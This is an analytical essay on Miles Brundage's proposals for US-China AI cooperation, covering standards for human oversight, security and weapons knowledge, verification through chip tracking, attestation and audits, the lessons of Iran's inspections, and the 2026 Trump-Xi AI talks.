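One reason he gave for thinking the group could manage this was that it would absorb ideas from all over the world and share only some of them, so its researchers would get more from each chip even if China had as many. That advantage depends on the project protecting its algorithms by giving each team only part of the secret. Brundage admitted that this might be impractical, and by March 2025 he had mostly given up on companies keeping algorithms secret. If the project couldn't keep them secret either, it would have extra time for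 safety only as long as it led in chips, which is a stronger reason to bring China in early than he gave in the post.

His later proposals mostly avoid this problem. In the RAND chapter, he suggests minimum security standards for perhaps the five to ten most capable AI projects, which suits a world with several leaders in AI.

### Kreps and Fearon

Kreps, a political scientist, disagrees with Brundage about speed. In her chapter, she applies the "security dilemma", in which steps one country takes to protect itself frighten another into doing the same. The dilemma is worst when governments cannot tell what a rival has or intends, as in the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. AI progress is harder to observe than missiles, so she would hurry through the years before AGI. Once AGI exists, governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how a rival might interpret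 a blockade or sanctions.

She assumes that governments could follow one another's progress through published test results and the size of data centres. This is the weak point of her argument, because a country in a close race has good reason to hide both. She acknowledges that a country that is open while its rival is secretive may lose out.

Kreps and Brundage also expect very different timelines. Kreps thinks full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, and such a long period of uncertainty could well be the main danger. If Brundage's shorter timeline is right, there is little of that period left to shorten, and going faster mostly means less testing.

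James Fearon, who also wrote for the volume, doubts that the winner would gain much military power over a nuclear-armed rival. He says AGI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would require finding every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, with no realistic test beforehand, while the defender could add decoys and disconnect its control systems from outside networks. A missile shield could not stop a bomb smuggled across a border.

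North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon concludes that neither an all-out race nor an attack on a rival's AI programme would be worthwhile. If he is right, the commission's case for a crash programme is much weaker, and so is the reasoning that would lead a government into the preemptive war Brundage describes.

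Governments may still act on a mistaken fear. Karl Mueller, another contributor, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, and Brundage's scenario likewise requires only a leader who thinks a rival is close to neutralising the country's deterrent. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely but worries that each side's fear of the other could become dangerous during an intense crisis. He also accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. His view of terrorism is close to Brundage's. He expects the worst effects of AGI to include wider access to weapons of mass destruction, and he thinks the United States and China could share an interest in limiting that access.

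### His forecasts

Brundage sees the matter as urgent because he expects AI to advance quickly. In December 2024, on the day OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, he wrote in *Time's Up for AI Policy* that superhuman coding and mathematics were coming much sooner than many people expected. In the RAND chapter, he predicted that AI would probably be superhuman in almost all aspects of both by the end of 2025, and in almost all other computer work by the end of 2027.

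He was too early about coding. Even forecasters known for expecting fast progress revised their dates. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, predicted that by the middle of that year AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the scenario's timeline, reports that by January 2026 two of the main forecasters expected AI to surpass the best engineers at AI companies only in late 2029 or early 2032. This standard is stricter than Brundage's, but they clearly did not think superhuman coding had arrived.

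Progress then sped up. On 14 January 2026, a forecaster at METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, published predictions for the year. A month later, the forecaster wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that the software engineering predictions already felt "much too conservative". Later in 2026, AI proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for generations, so Brundage's forecast for mathematics looks early rather than wrong.

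The forecast for 2027 has a year left to run. People already give AI a good deal of analytical work. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) used two models for much of the scoring of ten AI forecasts that August, though the published verdicts were still the writer's own. Brundage allowed for this, saying there might be demand for a person in the loop long after 2027. He was predicting what computers will be able to do, so employment figures alone won't show whether he was right.

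## What agreement with China does he propose, and could it be checked?

In April 2025, Brundage and Werner called their combination of competition and cooperation with China a "dual-track strategy". They admitted that nobody can simply compete on capabilities and share everything about safety, because the two are closely connected. Their precedent is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union competed for nuclear superiority and for reactor sales in developing countries, but still signed arms control treaties, supported rules against the spread of nuclear weapons and set up hotlines.

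The two authors thought Trump's style of deal-making might suit this strategy, because in his first term he had based deals on shared interests more than shared values. They argued that a president who cares less about a liberal world order has less to quarrel about with Beijing and may find it easier to agree on one narrow subject. They also cited Dean Ball, a policy scholar who had argued that Republicans might focus on catastrophic risks, whereas the Biden administration tended to mix AI with many social issues. They quoted Trump's remark that AI could become "the rabbit that gets away" as a sign that he understood the danger of losing control. That is a lot to read into one remark, but they were right that he might negotiate, since he opened talks on AI with Xi Jinping about a year later.

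The article included little about the terms of an agreement. That September, in his chapter of the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage called for common standards, ways to verify that each side keeps them, and incentives to comply. He hoped these would turn unbridled competition into "competitive coexistence".

### The standards

Brundage looks for rules that each government would want its rival to follow. The simplest is human oversight of AI. People will disagree about which tasks to hand over to AI, but he thinks those disagreements are minor compared with losing control of a system entirely, which neither government wants to happen in the other's country. Biden and Xi set a small precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons.

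His minimum security standard for the most capable AI projects is more awkward, because each country could gain from hacking the other. But both would lose if terrorists or smaller states stole a leading model. Brundage compares this to nuclear command systems, which each government would on the whole prefer its rival to protect well. He adds that AI may be so hard to secure that both countries will remain insecure unless they openly test chip designs together.

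His last standard would keep AI from giving people the knowledge to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. For a model that stays on its developer's servers, he suggests that extracting the dangerous knowledge should cost more than obtaining it another way. A developer whose model fails that test would have to give notice before releasing it. For models that anyone can download, he wants rigorous assessments of how much danger the release adds. He expects such rules only to buy time while societies prepare, and he concedes that the Soviet Union blatantly violated the treaty banning biological weapons.

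The rule for downloadable models would probably be the hardest to negotiate. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private, so strict assessments would restrict China more. Brundage doesn't discuss this imbalance.

All three standards would let both countries keep building more powerful AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict large training runs and dangerous research until development can go ahead safely. Brundage asks for much less, so his agreement should be easier to accept. But it may not be easier to verify, because inspectors would have to judge how a company runs its AI as well as how much computing power it uses.

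### How verification would work

Verification would start with locating chips. Few companies make them, and they are hard to hide in large data centres. Brundage imagines a system modelled on the international agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites. If China builds more of its own chips, inspectors will have to learn a second supply chain, but he thinks they can still follow it as long as chip factories remain extremely expensive.

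A chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, because a company in one country can operate a data centre in another. Smugglers also hide where chips end up. In October 2026, the American authorities charged a Californian man with smuggling more than $300 million of AI servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore (Popa, 2026, *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China*).

The next step is to account for what the chips do. A chip can perform only so many operations a second, so inspectors who know how many chips a country has can work out the most computing it could have done and compare this with its records. Brundage calls the computing power that nobody can account for "dark compute", and he wants to reduce it to an acceptable level.

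An illustration with made-up numbers shows how low that level might have to be. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 95% of them. The other 50,000 each perform 4×10^14 operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in training. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they could perform:

50,000 × (4×10^14) × (7.8×10^6) ≈ 1.6×10^26 operations

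The missing 5% of chips would be enough to secretly train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold above which SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, covers a model. To prevent this, inspectors would have to account for about 97% of the chips if the secret project had 90 days, and more than 99% if it had a year. If the servers in the smuggling case cost $40,000 per chip, they would hold about 7,500 chips, which could pass the threshold in a little over a year.

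Cheating would be harder in practice, because the project would have to connect its chips and power them without attracting attention, and 50,000 chips would need perhaps 70 megawatts. But better training methods would make cheating easier. If Amodei's guess of a fourfold improvement each year is right, a limit that looks safe now would soon be too high.

Accounting also doesn't show whether the records are true. Brundage suggests special hardware that could confirm certain facts about a model. For example, a chip could use a secret key to sign a record of its work, and the other government could check the signature without seeing the model or its training data. The record might confirm that a model had not changed much since its last inspection. But the country under inspection would keep the chips in its own buildings and have plenty of time and skilled people to tamper with them. MIRI's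 *Summary* (2026) of verification methods warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-funded government. Even if the chips were secure, the signatures would cover only the facts that the designers chose to record.

Judging whether a model is safe requires independent audits of the kind that AVERI, Brundage's institute, promotes. Auditors can find a dangerous ability, but they can't prove that a model has none. MIRI also says AI is improving faster than evaluators' ability to test it. Audits may expose trade secrets too, so Brundage wants methods that reveal as little as possible beyond whether a company has broken the rules.

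Confidence-building measures could begin before any of this technology is ready. Brundage lists joint research on AI safety, meetings between safety teams, visits to each other's laboratories and advance notice of major releases. These would give officials and researchers practice working together, but a government could do all of them while running a secret project elsewhere.

None of these steps easily separates civilian from military use. Brundage doubts that outsiders could tell the two apart just by looking at a data centre, but he has some hope for a combination of hardware and software, citing *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report he co-wrote. He thinks checking the many smaller AI systems is infeasible, and notes that past arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation.

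### What Iran showed about inspectors

In June 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran, Brundage asked what the war meant for proposals to create an "IAEA for AI". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. An AI version would need access to the largest data centres, and almost every country would have to trust it to report the facts without taking sides. Brundage likes the idea and thinks computing power is easier to monitor than nuclear material, since there is one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers.

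He wrote that the real IAEA largely had both access and credibility, and Iran was bombed anyway. Inspectors can establish what a country is doing, but they can't decide how others should respond to a country that no longer wants to follow the rules, so an inspectorate also needs a political agreement behind it. He thought the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran might have prevented the crisis if it had still been in force.

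He also described a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran had enriched far more easily than they could tell whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether they had. With AI, inspectors might be able to monitor the ten largest data centres but not the largest hundred or thousand. They might also miss a company turning off a safety feature because it slowed automated research.

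The 2015 deal was designed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, which would give diplomats time to respond. Brundage thinks the equivalent period for AI could conceivably be hours, minutes or even seconds, although the most dangerous steps might take months. He wondered whether trustworthy AI auditors could watch for such steps and admitted that nobody knows. If the period is hours or less, inspections every few months would mostly find steps that had already been taken.

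### Would inspections reveal too much?

Kreps describes a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries would be safer if both were open, but each risks being open while the other is secretive. The problem is worse with code than it was with missiles, because a government can copy code, hide it or show only part of it. Brundage proposes beginning with chips, which are much harder to hide. Kreps suggests that countries open up gradually, so neither has to risk everything at once.

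Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to the volume, are more pessimistic. They say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost the same and are spread through the whole economy. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks and aircraft, but they argue that to verify what an advanced AI model is for, an inspector would need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the country uses it. They call an IAEA for AI "fundamentally flawed" because no government would reveal so much to a rival.

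Brundage doesn't answer Vaynman and Volpe by name, but he would limit inspections to a few frontier systems and use methods that leak little information. The disagreement is partly about technology that doesn't exist yet. Their objection is strong for now, but if a chip can reliably prove a fact about a model without revealing the model, inspectors will need less access than Vaynman and Volpe assume.

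They would have an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies make military AI easy to recognise, for example with digital watermarks or separate hardware. Members would share technology only with countries that accepted the same rules, as nuclear exporters already do. But a government that wanted to cheat could leave off the watermark. The cartel could catch this only by auditing military systems, which seems at least as intrusive as what Brundage wants.

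They also say a cartel can work only if cheating brings a small and short-lived advantage, and the same is true of Brundage's plan. If a few months of secret progress could give one country a permanent lead, even a little dark compute would make the plan unworkable.

Technology alone can't settle how much uncertainty to accept. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

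Daley thinks a modest AI agreement, under which each country declares its large training runs, could face similar trouble. Better AI would help inspectors detect cheating but also help them extract secrets from the same records, so better verification could make a government less willing to allow it.

### Chips, off-switches and force

Brundage would give countries access to new chips, chip-design tools and large cloud services only if they followed the rules and accepted inspections. If a country broke the rules or left the agreement, suppliers could stop exports or switch off its chips remotely. Other governments could add tariffs, financial restrictions, visa bans or a full embargo. In extreme cases, such as when AI was helping to spread weapons of mass destruction, a coalition could threaten military action. He wants clear triggers for each response. He would also offer some rewards for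 complying, such as early access to commercial products.

Much of this would be hard to reconcile with his earlier advice to reassure Beijing. American companies design many of the chips, so Washington might be able to shut down a Chinese data centre while Beijing could not shut down an American one. Brundage says the switches would need careful design to protect privacy and security, but he doesn't say who would control them. Mueller, writing in the same volume, notes that a country can sometimes reassure a rival by leaving itself open to punishment. China might therefore be more willing to accept switches that let each country shut down the other's data centres, but Congress might not accept them.

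The leverage could also be self-defeating, because a government that fears a foreign off-switch has good reason to buy domestic chips. Once the country can make enough of them, the threat no longer works. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American restrictions would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

American critics dislike the bargain for a different reason. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) says Washington should reject any deal that relaxes export controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. Brundage's version is stricter because China would also have to accept verification, but it would still give China better chips before anyone had shown that the verification worked.

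He anticipates the objection that threatening force resembles the preemptive war he warns about. He replies that force would punish the violation of a clear standard, whereas a preemptive war arises partly because no standard exists. A clear standard helps only if both governments accept the inspectors' findings. Few leaders would believe a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres, so in practice the threat would apply much more to smaller countries than to China.

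Events in Iran after Brundage's June post also suggest that force can end inspections. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the attacks (Stimson Center, *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA*). Iran's president accused the agency of presenting false reports (RUSI, *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*). A year later, the United States and Iran still publicly disagreed about whether they had arranged for inspectors to return (FDD, *To Police Any New Nuclear Deal, IAEA Access Is Needed*, 2026).

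In their article, he and Werner suggested gentler forms of reassurance. The American government would pay to fix security flaws in widely used open-source software and support its declaration on responsible military AI with confidence-building measures. These steps would threaten nobody, but they would do little to stop a country that had decided to cheat.

### The talks of 2026

Official talks between the two governments began poorly in Geneva in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted. Official talks came up again at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. China announced a new dialogue as a formal result, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) notes that Washington did not immediately issue a matching statement.

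Both governments confirmed the dialogue when Xi visited Washington in September. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), they would discuss the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American statement called the subject "super intelligence", a name Trump prefers, while the Chinese one kept "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

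Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its chip controls just beforehand, so it was pursuing both of Brundage's tracks in the same week. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

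The incident channel resembles Brundage's confidence-building measures, and the Shenzhen understanding covers part of his standard on human oversight. But "involved" could mean anything from a person choosing each target to a person approving a plan that a machine wrote, and nobody outside an army could easily tell which. The governments have announced no common rules on security or weapons knowledge, no inspections, and no penalties.

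Some American analysts want the talks to stay modest. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) favour exchanging technical advice without negotiating, and would not discuss export controls. R Street's commentary *AI Dialogue with China* warns that binding agreements can weaken whichever country honours them. Brundage would agree that trust isn't enough, which is why he works so much on verification. IFP (2026), the think tank where he is a fellow, is closer to his view, recommending that the government use the dialogue to prepare verification measures.

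Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, American, Chinese and other researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* through the Safe AI Forum (Shih, Song et al., 2026). They examine how to turn broad goals into specific claims that each country can check. They discuss verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, which seem to correspond roughly to Brundage's audits, attestations and tracking of chips. Brundage is not a co-author, and he does not appear to have commented publicly on the paper or the 2026 talks.

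The paper matters partly because Chinese and American researchers wrote it together. Beijing would have an obvious reason to suspect a hidden back door in verification tools designed only in America, so the researchers discuss how the two countries could develop tools that both trust. They say that some methods are more developed than others, and that the methods still need research, testing and discussion with governments and companies.
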